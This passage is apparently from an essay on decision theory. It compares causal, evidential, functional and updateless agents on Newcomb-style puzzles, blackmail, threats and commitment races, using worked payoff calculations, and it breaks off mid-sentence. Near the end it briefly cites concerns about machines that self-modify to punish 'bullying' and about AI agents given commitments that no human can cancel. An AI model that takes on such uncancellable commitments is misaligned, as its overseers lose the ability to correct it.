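A functional agent sets the output of her decision function for the input "full box" and works out what would follow, including whether she would be likely to receive that input at all. If she found the second box empty, she would have nothing to lose by taking both. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore get these values for her two options on seeing the million:

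One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The $1,000 in the first line comes from the rare cases where the predictor wrongly expects her to two-box and leaves the second box empty. The $1,001,000 in the second line comes from the equally rare cases where it wrongly expects her to one-box.

She leaves the $1,000 behind. UDT gives the same sums and recommends the same choice. An agent who follows timeless decision theory also one-boxes, for the same reason that she pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker.

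Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the two problems have the same structure. In both, the agent receives something worth $1 million only if a good judge of character expects her to give up $1,000 afterwards. They suspect that people who would pay the driver but take both boxes are swayed by the details of the driver story, in which refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life.

The evidential agent would prefer not to see the boxes. If she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, so she can expect $11,000. With a blindfold on, she faces the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where she takes one box and can expect $990,000. She would pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold, just as Arntzenius's Mary would pay up to $7 for hers. This assumes that the predictor forecasts what she will actually do, taking the blindfold into account. If the predictor considers only what she would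 do on seeing a full box, the blindfold doesn't help.

A causal agent gains nothing from the blindfold because she takes both boxes either way. A functional agent would pay up to $10 to avoid wearing it. Blindfolded, she would take one box and average $990,000, but if she can look, she can take the $1,000 when she sees that the second box is empty.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for one-boxing mainly from its results. People who would one-box on seeing the million nearly always see it, while people who would two-box nearly always see an empty box.

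Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that that argument depends on whom we compare. If a causal and a functional agent both find a million in the box, the causal agent leaves with $1,000 more. The functional agent does better only if we also count how often each of them finds the million. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing a machine should count this, but he doesn't think it gives someone who can already see the million a reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

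Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they are somewhat tempted to take the second box. They answer that 99 out of 100 agents who would give in to that temptation see an empty box, and that comparing two agents who both see the million ignores those 99. Schwarz says of a similar case, in which a blackmailer demands money, that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises, and that seems true here too. The two sides agree on every payoff but disagree about whether the agent should still care about a risk that she can see has passed.

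Even an updateless agent can fail a version of this problem if it calculates what is in the box. Suppose the second box is closed, but the agent has far more computing power than the predictor and can simulate her. In *Another attempt to explain UDT*, cousin_it (2010) lists this among the open problems and says that the formal versions of UDT then available failed on it. In a later comment on that post, Dai explains that UDT 1.1 ignores what it observes when it weighs its options, but not what it calculates. The predictor might therefore reason that it will simulate her, treat her prediction as settled and take both boxes, so she leaves the box empty.

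### Counterfactual mugging

In transparent Newcomb, what the agent sees depends on how she would respond to it. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) introduces a puzzle in which what the agent sees depends only on a coin toss.

Omega, a predictor who is always right and never lies, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega gives her $100, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. The agent first hears of the game when Omega tells her that the coin has landed heads and asks for the money. There will be no second round. (Nesov's own stakes are $100 and $10,000, and his agent pays on tails.)

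Before the toss, the two policies are worth:

Paying: 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45

Refusing: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

An agent who had known about the game in advance would have committed herself to paying. Nesov imagines her signing a contract that fines her heavily if she refuses. Without that advance knowledge, a causal agent refuses after the toss because paying would cost her $10 and bring her nothing. An evidential agent also refuses, because paying is not evidence of any gain in a world where the coin landed heads. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, even a causal agent would seem to pay if the game were repeated, since paying now would improve her chances in the next round.

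A timeless agent also refuses. The coin doesn't depend on her computation, so it stays heads in both calculations, and she compares losing $10 with losing nothing. Her refusal follows from the procedure Yudkowsky described, although the wiki calls her answer undefined. Yudkowsky admitted in 2009 that he had no general theory under which the agent should pay.

An updateless agent never sets the probability of tails to zero. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai writes the game as a short program with two branches. The heads branch runs the agent on the input "heads" and subtracts the payment if it pays. The tails branch runs Omega's prediction of what the agent does on the same input. The agent's answer to "heads" therefore affects both branches, and each keeps its original weight of one half. The agent pays because the expected value of paying is $45 and that of refusing is $0. An FDT agent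 also pays.

MacDermott and colleagues show that an agent who wants to act as she would have precommitted must choose a policy instead of an action and must also stop conditioning on what she has observed. If she picks the best policy only after learning that the coin landed heads, she will pick a policy of refusing.

Paying can be the better policy even if Omega is an imperfect predictor. Suppose Omega predicts correctly with probability a, whether or not the agent would pay. On tails, an agent who would pay expects a × $100, and one who would refuse expects (1 − a) × $100. Paying is the better policy if the first amount exceeds the second by more than $10, which requires a to be above 0.55.

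The agent who has just handed over $10 is hard to describe as a winner. Nesov stipulates that the coin would land the same way in nearly every branch of a many-worlds universe, so she can't console herself that another version of her is $100 richer. He ends by asking whether giving up money for a merely counterfactual benefit counts as winning. In the reply his readers found most persuasive, she imagines that the coin landed tails and Omega tells her she would have received the money if she had been willing to pay on heads. She would then wish she were the type who pays, and she can't be that type if she refuses whenever the coin lands heads. A critic can accept all this and still say she has no reason to satisfy a wish she would have had in a world that doesn't exist.

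Paying may look less strange in a card game that *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats as equivalent. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob, who is good at working out how Alice thinks, then states his probability that the card is high. Suppose that Alice loses the square of that probability in dollars. She draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if she is someone who shows low cards, Bob will know that any card she hides is high, and he will say 1. Her two policies then cost her, on average:

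Show low cards: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $1 = $0.50

Never show a card: 0.5² × $1 = $0.25

An updateless Alice keeps her low card hidden and loses 25 cents that she could have saved, but the same policy would have let her keep a high card secret. Most people know, without imagining a superhuman predictor, that someone who speaks up whenever she has nothing to hide gives herself away when she stays silent.

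A reader of Nesov's post objected by inventing No-mega, a predictor that gives money to people who would have refused to pay Omega. That problem is unfair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, but an agent who thinks she might have met either predictor still has to consider both. If No-mega gives $100 and the probability of meeting it instead of Omega is p, a policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $45 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth p × $100. Paying is therefore better only if p is below 9/29, or about 31 percent.

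Another reader answered that once Omega has appeared, No-mega's existence is almost certainly irrelevant. That would satisfy most people, but an updateless agent can't use this answer, because it depends on updating on having met Omega. She pays because her prior gives No-mega too little weight to matter. The figure of $45 therefore assumes a prior in which Omega is much more likely than No-mega. Harder versions replace the coin with other evidence or with a mathematical fact, which makes the choice of prior matter more.

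### Death in Damascus

In the first two puzzles, causal agents know what to do, even if they end up worse off. But in a case first discussed by Gibbard and Harper, whichever option a causal agent expects to choose, the other looks better to her.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) uses a version with a small travel cost. Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death chose his city yesterday by predicting hers. His predictions are always right, and he can't change his plans. She dies if they are in the same city tomorrow. She values her life at $1,000.

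Let s be her probability that she will stay. Since Death is always right, s is also her probability that he will be in Damascus. Her causal expected utilities are:

Staying: (1 − s) × $1,000

Fleeing: s × $1,000 − $1

If she is 90 percent confident that she will stay, staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899, so she leans towards fleeing. But once she is 90 percent confident that she will flee, staying is worth $900 and fleeing $99.

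Joyce's solution is to have her keep deliberating. The result of each calculation is itself evidence about what she will do, and so about where Death is. She raises her probability for the act that looks better, but not all the way to certainty, and calculates again. She stops when the acts look equally good:

(1 − s) × $1,000 = s × $1,000 − $1

s = 1,001 / 2,000 = 0.5005

At this resting point, she gives herself a 50.05 percent chance of staying and a 49.95 percent chance of fleeing, and she values each act at $499.50. Joyce thinks she may then do either. Soares and Levinstein assume she decides with a mental coin whose bias matches those probabilities. Death can predict how the coin will land, but she can't. She therefore dies every time, and almost half the time she has also paid a dollar to flee to Aleppo.

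An evidential agent stays. Either choice would be a sure sign that Death is waiting in the same city, so she may as well save the dollar. A functional agent also stays, because she compares what would follow from each output of her decision function. If the function returned "flee", Death's copy of it would have returned "flee" too, so he would be in Aleppo and she would lose her life and $1. If it returned "stay", she would lose only her life. Her calculation doesn't use a forecast of her own choice, so becoming more confident that she will stay gives her no reason to change her mind. Timeless and updateless agents stay for essentially the same reason.

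Ahmed devised a variant in which the causal agent turns down a good chance of survival, a more serious loss than a dollar. Fleeing is now free, and for $1 the woman can buy a truly random coin and let it choose her city. Death can predict whether she will buy the coin but not how it will land. If she doesn't buy it, she will certainly die. If she does, she has a 50 percent chance of living, so the purchase is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499.

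Under CDT, she should not buy the coin. By her causal calculation, staying is worth (1 − s) × $1,000 and fleeing is worth s × $1,000. These add up to $1,000, so one or both must be worth at least $500, which is more than the $499 from buying the coin. She would refuse the coin even if it cost a cent. Evidential and functional agents compare $499 for buying with $0 for not buying, so they buy it.

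The causal calculation has her value going to one of the cities at $500 or more, even though she knows she will die without the coin. A causal theorist can reply that the figure is correct for each act taken separately, because whichever city she goes to, she would have lived if she had gone to the other. Soares and Levinstein call this cold comfort. The same mismatch between forecasting and choosing let Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller make money from the boxes.

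Soares and Levinstein allow that some other version of CDT might buy the coin. Causal theorists disagree about how to handle such cases. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that Arntzenius and Wallace's proposal, in which deliberation ends in a "mixed" decision, often depends on miscalculating expected utilities. He tentatively defends Joyce's approach instead.

To avoid depending on these details, Soares and Levinstein add a third destination. The woman can stay in Damascus, flee to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is worth $1,000. Anyone who dies on Olympus gets to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501, so dying there leaves her $500 ahead. Her payoffs are:

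| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Climbing is worse than either alternative in every column, so she can't climb under any version of CDT that forbids dominated acts. Since Death always finds her, she ends up with $0. Agents who follow evidential or functional decision theory climb and end up with $500.

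This is a problem for the dominance principle, but rejecting that principle doesn't commit anyone to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells hold that the causal dominance principle is false and give their own counterexamples. They still recommend two-boxing, based on a different principle that ties rational choice to guidance and to maximising actual value.

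FDT has a difficulty here too, because to reject Aleppo, the functional agent has to suppose that her decision function returned "flee". If it actually returns "stay", she is supposing something logically impossible. Soares and Levinstein admit that there is no full theory of how to reason from such suppositions, or of how similar two algorithms must be to count as copies. They still think the right answer to Death in Damascus is clear, because any correct theory should imply that if a function's output were different, the output of every exact copy would be different in the same way.

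### The toxin puzzle

In 1983, the philosopher Gregory Kavka published a puzzle about being rewarded for forming an intention. It grew out of his work on nuclear deterrence, where a country may want to intend to retaliate even though it would later have no reason to do so.

A billionaire offers you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it, and you may change your mind once you have the money.

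Kavka thought a rational person could not collect the money. By the afternoon, she will either have it or not, and drinking the toxin will only make her ill. She knows tonight that she won't drink it, and nobody can intend to do something they are sure they won't do.

Causal and evidential agents are in this position. Both would like to bind themselves before midnight, for example by hiring someone to make them drink. Without such help, neither can form the intention.

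Suppose that a day's illness is as bad as losing $1,000, and that at midnight the billionaire uses a scanner that finds an intention only in people who will go through with it. An updateless or functional agent then compares two policies:

Drinking: $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $999,000

Not drinking: $0

She drinks, so at midnight she can intend to drink in the ordinary way, by expecting to do it. A timeless agent does the same. None of them has to intend something she will have no reason to do, because by her own theory, the fact that drinking is the better policy still gives her a reason to drink in the afternoon.

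Gauthier also thought that she should drink. On his view, the rational act in the afternoon is the one that makes her life go best among those compatible with the intention she sincerely formed the night before. His agent drinks partly because she committed herself, whereas an updateless agent would decide to drink by working out the best policy from scratch.

The case for drinking depends on how closely the intentions the scanner detects match later acts, which Kavka's story leaves open. His billionaire pays for the intention alone, and people sometimes sincerely intend to do something and then lose their nerve. Someone who could arrange to do that would get the full $1,000,000 and stay healthy, which is $1,000 better than drinking, and UDT would recommend that policy if it were available. Even a loose connection can justify drinking, though, because a $1,000 illness is worth accepting if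 being someone who drinks raises the chance of the $1,000,000 by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

Whether the puzzle is fair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense depends on the same question. If the billionaire is in effect predicting whether she will drink, her payoff depends on what she would do, and the case is another version of Parfit's hitchhiker. If he rewards the intention regardless of what she would later do, her payoff depends on her state of mind, and their claims for FDT don't cover the case.

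Someone who agrees with Kavka can still ask the agent what she expects to gain by drinking the toxin once the money is in her bank account. She can't point to any future benefit. She can only answer that if the lack of one were enough to stop her now, she would have foreseen this at midnight, and the scanner would have found no intention to drink, so she wouldn't have been paid.

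## Do these theories protect an agent from threats?

A blackmailer makes money only from victims who pay, so someone expected to refuse should receive few threats. Refusing is harder when a threat comes anyway and paying is cheaper. An updateless or functional agent can still refuse, because her theory has her follow the policy that looked best before the threat. But the policy protects her only from threateners who can tell what she would do and who change their plans because of it.

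### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares work through a case in which a blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and the agent. She has written a program that, once started, sends the agent a letter demanding $1,000 and publishes the information unless the agent wires her the money within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and the blackmailer can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts the agent perfectly and starts the program only if she expects the agent to pay.

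A causal agent who receives the letter pays, because the program is already running and she will lose $1,000 if she pays or $1,000,000 if she refuses. An evidential agent has updated on the letter, so she makes the same comparison and pays too. The blackmailer predicts that both will pay and therefore starts the program against both. Either agent would have paid up to $1,000 in advance for a device that forced her to refuse, because the blackmailer would then have left her alone.

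An agent who follows functional decision theory chooses how her decision function responds to the blackmailer's letter. If the function outputs "pay", the blackmailer starts the program and she loses $1,000. If it outputs "refuse", the blackmailer expects no money and never starts the program, so she gets no letter and loses nothing. She therefore refuses, and updateless and timeless agents do too, for much the same reason.

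### How accurate must the blackmailer be?

Suppose the blackmailer always threatens people who would pay, but also threatens a fraction e of those who would refuse, because she misjudges them. The two policies then lose, on average:

Paying: $1,000

Refusing: e × $1,000,000

Refusing is better only if e is below 0.001, or 0.1 percent. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, the functional agent refuses at an error rate of 0.09 percent, where refusing loses $900. They also say she pays at 0.011 percent, but refusing would then lose only $110, so they probably meant 0.11 percent, at which refusing would lose $1,100.

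Whether refusing is the better policy depends on the ratio of the payment to the damage and on how often agents who would refuse are threatened anyway. In the case of the researcher with the virus, who demands $100 million to prevent a loss of $150 million, refusing is better as long as he attacks fewer than two-thirds of the agents who would refuse. In mechanical blackmail the damage is a thousand times the payment, so refusing is better only if the blackmailer predicts extremely accurately. If she were right 99 percent of the time, like the predictor in Newcomb's problem, paying would lose 0.99 × $1,000 = $990 on average and refusing would lose 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, so a functional agent would pay her.

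This assumes that the agent must either always pay or always refuse. She may do better with a random device whose odds the blackmailer can read but whose result she can't predict. Suppose the agent refuses with probability 0.2 percent, and the blackmailer cares about her average profit. Since the program also costs the blackmailer $1,000,000 if it runs to the end, threatening this agent earns her:

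0.998 × $1,000 − 0.002 × $1,000,000 = −$1,002

So the blackmailer has no reason to make the threat. A small chance of refusal is enough to deter her because she has so much to lose. If she makes the threat by mistake, the agent loses 0.998 × $1,000 + 0.002 × $1,000,000 = $2,998 on average, instead of the $1,000,000 it would lose by always refusing. Even if she makes this mistake 1 percent of the time, the policy loses only about $30 on average.

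### After the letter arrives

Suppose the blackmailer misjudges a functional agent who always refuses, and sends her the letter. Yudkowsky and Soares say that she should still refuse, even though she knows about the mistake and refusing will cost her $1,000,000.

Schwarz calls this kind of advice insane. In his version, you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it were revealed, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer predicts people's choices extremely reliably, though not infallibly. You are certain you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not discourage anyone else. Schwarz says you should obviously pay. People who refuse are unlikely to receive such a demand, but he considers this irrelevant because you have already received one and can't change that.

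A reader called dxu, quoted by another reader in the comments on Schwarz's post, objects that the story doesn't specify which "you" is deciding. It could be the real victim or a hypothetical one the blackmailer imagines to make her prediction. If you would refuse, you are probably the hypothetical one. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. He understands the idea but finds no argument in the reply that it matters to rational choice.

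He seems right that the reply doesn't give a causal theorist a reason to refuse. A functional agent, without doubting that she is real, can say that her refusal belongs to a policy that loses less on average, and that she would be abandoning the policy if she paid whenever it failed. The general dispute behind this case is whether that is a good reason to act on a policy *after* it has failed.

With Schwarz's figures, the case for refusing also depends on an extraordinarily accurate predictor. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000 and silence costs $1, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer threatens fewer than one in a million of the people who would refuse. If she is less accurate than that, FDT recommends paying, as Schwarz does.

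Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) makes a similar objection to Gauthier. Two people on a desert island can read each other's dispositions. One makes a habit of threatening to set off a bomb, hoping to enslave the other. The second man protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Parfit thinks it was rational for the second man to become someone who ignores threats, but that it would be irrational for him to die for a coconut. An updateless agent would consider how likely such a lapse was from the start. If it was unlikely enough, and slavery bad enough, he would refuse to hand over the coconut.

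Another way to build an agent that blackmailers avoid, Schwarz suggests, is to keep CDT and change what the agent cares about. Suppose she is so proud that taking the blackmailer down with her is worth more than $999,000 to her. She then refuses to pay by ordinary causal reasoning, and a blackmailer who can read her character leaves her alone. But she would also refuse to pay a blackmailer whom her pride could not deter, whereas a functional agent would pay. A causal agent without this pride would also want to acquire it before the blackmailer examined her, so the proposal doesn't make ordinary CDT reflectively consistent.

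### XOR blackmail

XOR blackmail works on evidential agents but not on causal ones. ("XOR" is the logician's "exclusive or", which means that exactly one of two things is true.) In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who is always honest, and for simplicity never wrong, finds out whether the rumour is true. She then drafts a letter asking for $1,000 and sends it only in one of these two situations:

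- The house has no termites, and the agent will pay on receiving the letter.
- The house has termites, and the agent will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains all this. An evidential agent who reads it pays, because she reasons that if she pays, she has no termites and loses only $1,000, while if she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000.

Let p be the probability of termites. On average, the two types of agent lose:

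Paying type: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

Refusing type: p × $1,000,000

An agent who would pay loses (1 − p) × $1,000 more on average than one who would refuse, and has termites just as often. If p is 1 percent, the extra loss is $990. Her willingness to pay affects only when the letter comes. A payer receives it when her house is sound, and a refuser when it is infested.

In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, a machine that trades shares assigns a 0.4 percent probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the sender of the message asks for $100 million. The expected loss from the scandal is $0.6 million. A machine using evidential decision theory would pay the $100 million whenever there was no scandal, which adds an expected loss of $99.6 million.

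Before the letter arrives, an evidential agent can make these calculations too, and she would pay up to (1 − p) × $1,000 for a device that made her refuse to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the tickle defence doesn't help her, because she pays even if she knows her own desires perfectly. A ratifiability test doesn't help either, because she still prefers to pay once she knows that she will.

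Causal and functional agents both refuse, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Suppose each has received the letter and has termites. The causal agent says she would still have received the letter and would have lost another $1,000, which would require the infallible predictor to be wrong. The functional agent says the predictor would have foreseen the payment and sent no letter, but the termites would still be there.

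Both answers favour refusing because neither makes the termites depend on the payment. In mechanical blackmail, the damage does depend on whether the blackmailer expects payment, so the causal agent pays because it treats the letter as fixed.

### Threateners who are not deterred

Despite its name, XOR blackmail involves no threat, since the letter's sender can't put termites in anyone's house. With a real threat, a policy of refusing to give in helps only if it makes the threat less likely.

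Suppose a blackmailer can't tell who would pay and sends the same demand to half the population. A program will do $1,000,000 of damage to each recipient who doesn't pay $1,000. On average, someone who would pay loses 0.5 × $1,000 = $500, and someone who would refuse loses 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000, so an updateless agent pays. The blackmailer might give up if enough people refused, but one person's refusal alone won't bring that about. Refusing could matter, however, if many of the victims reason in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that agents who follow functional decision theory and know that they reason alike would all vote in an election that none could swing alone. By the same argument, they could all refuse a mass blackmailer.

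A blackmailer who predicts people's responses perfectly may still make the threat if she doesn't mind a refusal. She might enjoy the damage or want to make an example of someone. If she threatens everyone, whatever they would do, paying loses $1,000 and refusing loses $1,000,000, so an agent that follows functional decision theory pays.

The agent also pays if the blackmailer could once have been dissuaded but committed to going ahead before learning anything about her. Her disposition to refuse can't deter a blackmailer who commits without checking for it. But a blackmailer who can foresee this has a reason to commit early, and an agent who can foresee that commitment has a reason to refuse even blackmailers who have already committed, so each side wants the other to respond to its policy.

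### Telling a threat from an offer

A functional agent refuses to pay the blackmailer but pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. Summarising this as "reject threats and accept offers" requires a way to distinguish threats from offers.

*Coercive Offers* discusses a test that the philosopher Hillel Steiner proposed in 1975. It compares how well the recipient does if she complies, if she doesn't comply, and if nobody makes the proposal. With an offer, complying is best, and not complying leaves her where she would have been without the proposal. With a threat, she does best without the proposal, next best if she complies, and worst if she doesn't. By this test, the driver makes an offer, because a hitchhiker who won't pay stays in the desert, where she would have been anyway. The blackmailer makes a threat, because her victim would have lost nothing without the proposal. A "throffer" combines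 the two, so the recipient does better than without the proposal if she complies and worse if she doesn't. *Coercive Offers* objects that the test excludes offers the recipient would rather decline, such as an offer of $1 for her house.

It is harder to say what would have happened without the proposal. According to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, most philosophical work on coercion since Nozick's 1969 essay relies on a baseline of this kind. Nozick's baseline was the normal course of events. According to the course notes *Coercion* (2026), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they would normally have been, yet is only making them a poorer offer.

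*Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* argues that the payoffs alone can't supply the baseline, and that the advice not to respond to blackmail therefore leaves most of the work to intuition. We can see the problem in a case where a neighbour asks for $1,000 not to build a wall that would take $5,000 off the value of the agent's house. Once she has asked, the agent can lose $1,000 by paying or $5,000 by refusing. But the value of each policy depends on why the neighbour asked:

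| | Neighbour wants the wall for privacy | Neighbour wants only the money |
|---|---|---|
| Policy of paying | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Policy of refusing | −$5,000 | $0 |

In the first column, she will build the wall unless somebody pays her not to, so paying is better. In the second, she would never have mentioned a wall if she had expected a refusal, so refusing is better.

An updateless or functional agent can decide whether to pay without first classifying the demand as a threat or an offer. She compares what the neighbour would do expecting payment with what the neighbour would do expecting refusal. She refuses if paying demands of this kind attracts more of them and leaves her worse off, and she pays if it brings her opportunities she is glad to have. We could even define threats as the demands she refuses on this basis and offers as the ones she pays.

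But the theory doesn't specify what the neighbour would have done if she had expected the agent to refuse. The agent has to get that from her prior or from her graph of how things depend on one another, so the theories presuppose the fact that a baseline is meant to capture. The neighbour also has a reason to hide this fact, because her threat will look like an offer if she can convince the agent that she loves walls. She might even develop a real taste for walls because she expects it to be profitable. The agent will pay if her model starts after the neighbour has acquired that taste, but if it goes back further, she may see that the taste depends on her paying, and refuse.

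### Making threats and carrying them out

The reasoning that leads an agent to refuse a blackmailer can also lead her to make threats of her own. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, observes that carrying out a threat is usually harmful to the threatener or irrational, so the threatener has to find some way to make it believable. An updateless agent's threats are believable, at least to people who can tell how she makes decisions, because she will carry out a threat even when doing so harms her, if making it was part of the best policy.

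LessWrong's introduction to updateless decision theory (UDT) gives the example of Alice, who says that she will hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. He steals something small. A causal agent in Alice's position would let it go, because revenge would only leave her worse off. Standard game theory gives the same result. It accounts for the fact that Bob wouldn't steal from someone who was sure to retaliate, but it normally rules out plans that include a step the agent would not want to take when the time came, whereas UDT allows them.

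Suppose the theft costs Alice $100 and revenge costs her another $500. If Bob would steal from a forgiving Alice half the time, she loses 0.5 × $100 = $50 on average by being forgiving. If he would steal from a vengeful Alice with probability t, she loses t × $600 on average by being vengeful. Vengeance is therefore the better policy if t is below one-twelfth, or about 8 percent. In that case, an updateless Alice who made this calculation would hunt Bob down after a theft, even though revenge would then cost her $500 and gain her nothing.

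*Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) describes a nation that can prevent an attack only if it really intends to retaliate with nuclear weapons, because leaks or spies would probably expose a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people and might destroy humanity, so the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. An agent using UDT can count those deaths against a policy of retaliation, but it weights them by the probability that deterrence fails. If that probability is small enough and the benefit of deterrence large enough, the agent will form the intention and retaliate if attacked.

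Gauthier once defended a similar conclusion. MacIntosh (1991) explains in *Retaliation Rationalized* that Gauthier started from the claim that it is rational to intend an act if forming the intention maximises expected utility, even when performing the act does not. Gauthier later partly withdrew his defence of deterrence in *Assure and Threaten* (1994).

Gauthier imagines two farmers who share the upkeep of a lane. One plans to stop helping, and the other threatens to let the lane fall apart if he does. If the threat fails, carrying it out leaves her without a usable lane, which is worse than maintaining it alone. She would have been better off if she had never made the threat. But if she promises to help a neighbour with his harvest in return for his help, she is better off even after keeping the promise than if she had never made it. Gauthier therefore thought it rational to keep such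 promises but normally not to carry out failed threats.

He made an exception for threats that belong to a broader policy. A company that always retaliates when competitors cut their prices may lose money on one occasion but still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy, so retaliating can be rational. But he ruled out what he called apocalyptic threats, which if carried out would harm the agent more than the whole policy could ever benefit it.

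UDT has no such limit. Suppose a threat has a 99.9 percent chance of working, which would gain the agent $10,000, and carrying it out if it fails would cost her $1,000,000. Making it is worth:

0.999 × $10,000 − 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $8,990

If an updateless agent can deter people only with a sincere threat, and has no better option, she makes the threat and carries it out if it fails. Gauthier's agent would not carry it out, because once the threat had failed she would see that her policy had left her far worse off than having no policy. She knows this in advance, so she can't sincerely make the threat and has to do without the $8,990.

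Both calculations take the other side's response as given. Gauthier suspected that threats might benefit the threatener only when the target is less than fully rational, because a fully rational target may adopt a policy of resisting threats. If Bob is updateless too, he may decide to steal no matter what Alice threatens, so that she has no reason to threaten him.

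## What happens when several agents each try to commit first?

If Alice and Bob are both updateless, the one who learns of the other's commitment while still willing to adjust will give way, so each has a reason to commit first. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents who care only about consequences will tend to get into such races. He calls them both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might give in and yield to any threat they believe.

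### Demanding $8 out of $10

Suppose Ann and Beth each demand a share of $10. If the demands add up to $10 or less, each gets what she demanded. Otherwise both get nothing. Any two demands that add up to exactly $10, such as $5 and $5 or $8 and $2, form a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither player can gain by changing only her own demand.

If Ann commits to $8 and Beth finds out before choosing, Beth's best reply is to demand $2. So each of them may want to commit to $8 straight away instead of waiting to see what the other does. If both wait, let's say they split the money evenly. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell:

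| | Beth commits to $8 | Beth waits |
|---|---|---|
| Ann commits to $8 | $0, $0 | $8, $2 |
| Ann waits | $2, $8 | $5, $5 |

Competing to commit first has the structure of Chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver can win by visibly throwing out her steering wheel, but if both drivers do this, they crash.

Let q be the probability, by Ann's estimate, that Beth commits. Then:

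Committing: (1 − q) × $8

Waiting: q × $2 + (1 − q) × $5

Committing is better if the other agent commits with a probability below 0.6. If each commits with a probability of 0.6, neither can gain by changing her behaviour alone. Both then commit 36 percent of the time and get nothing. Each averages $3.20, but would get $5 if both waited.

### Why thinking longer can hurt

Beth can end up $6 worse off in this game by learning more, although more information usually helps an agent choose. If she keeps thinking until she has worked out that Ann will demand $8 no matter what, the most she can get is $2. Ann can safely commit to demanding $8 if she foresees that Beth will work this out. Beth might have got the $8 herself if she had stopped thinking earlier and committed.

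Kokotajlo stresses that "first" does not refer to clock time. What matters is how much each agent knows about the other when she commits. Ann could live a century after Beth and still win, if Beth predicted Ann's demand before settling on her own. A simple agent can even have an advantage over a cleverer one, since she can't model her opponent well enough to find out that she ought to give in. (This depends on the game. In rock-paper-scissors, everyone would like to know the other player's move first.)

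The race therefore pushes agents to commit while they still know little, and their commitments may turn out to be incompatible. In Kokotajlo's example, two machines modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One counts it as bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both parties the same fraction of the most each could have gained.

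The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions often agree, but suppose Beth has no use for more than $5 of the $10. The Nash solution gives each person $5, because 5 × 5 is larger than 6 × 4 or the product of any other split. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives each person the same fraction of the most she could have hoped for, which is $10 for Ann and $5 for Beth. That fraction is two-thirds, so Ann gets $6.67 and Beth gets $3.33. If Ann punishes anyone who leaves her less than $6.67, and Beth punishes anyone who leaves her less than $5, no division will satisfy them both.

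Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents may commit before they are wise enough to foresee this problem and choose better commitments, because each benefits individually from committing sooner, though all would benefit from learning more first. He isn't certain that this is a big problem. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that people may gain an advantage by delegating commitments to AI agents, because a commitment may be believable only if no human can cancel it.

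### Two updateless agents can still clash

Updatelessness seems to solve this problem, since an updateless Beth needn't give in just because Ann announced a demand first. But Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, which makes it another way of trying to commit first.

It also protects Beth only from what she observes, not from what she calculates. If Beth calculates from Ann's code that Ann will demand $8 regardless, she treats that demand as fixed, and $2 is again her best option. To avoid this, she has to settle her policy before she calculates. The race is then over the order in which the agents reason about each other. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai lists among the open problems how to make an agent updateless about logic as well as about observations.

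Even if nobody calculates too much, two updateless agents may hold priors that don't fit together. Suppose Ann starts out 90 percent confident that the other player will adapt to her policy and take whatever it leaves, and gives a 10 percent chance to a player who demands $8 regardless. Two of her policies are worth:

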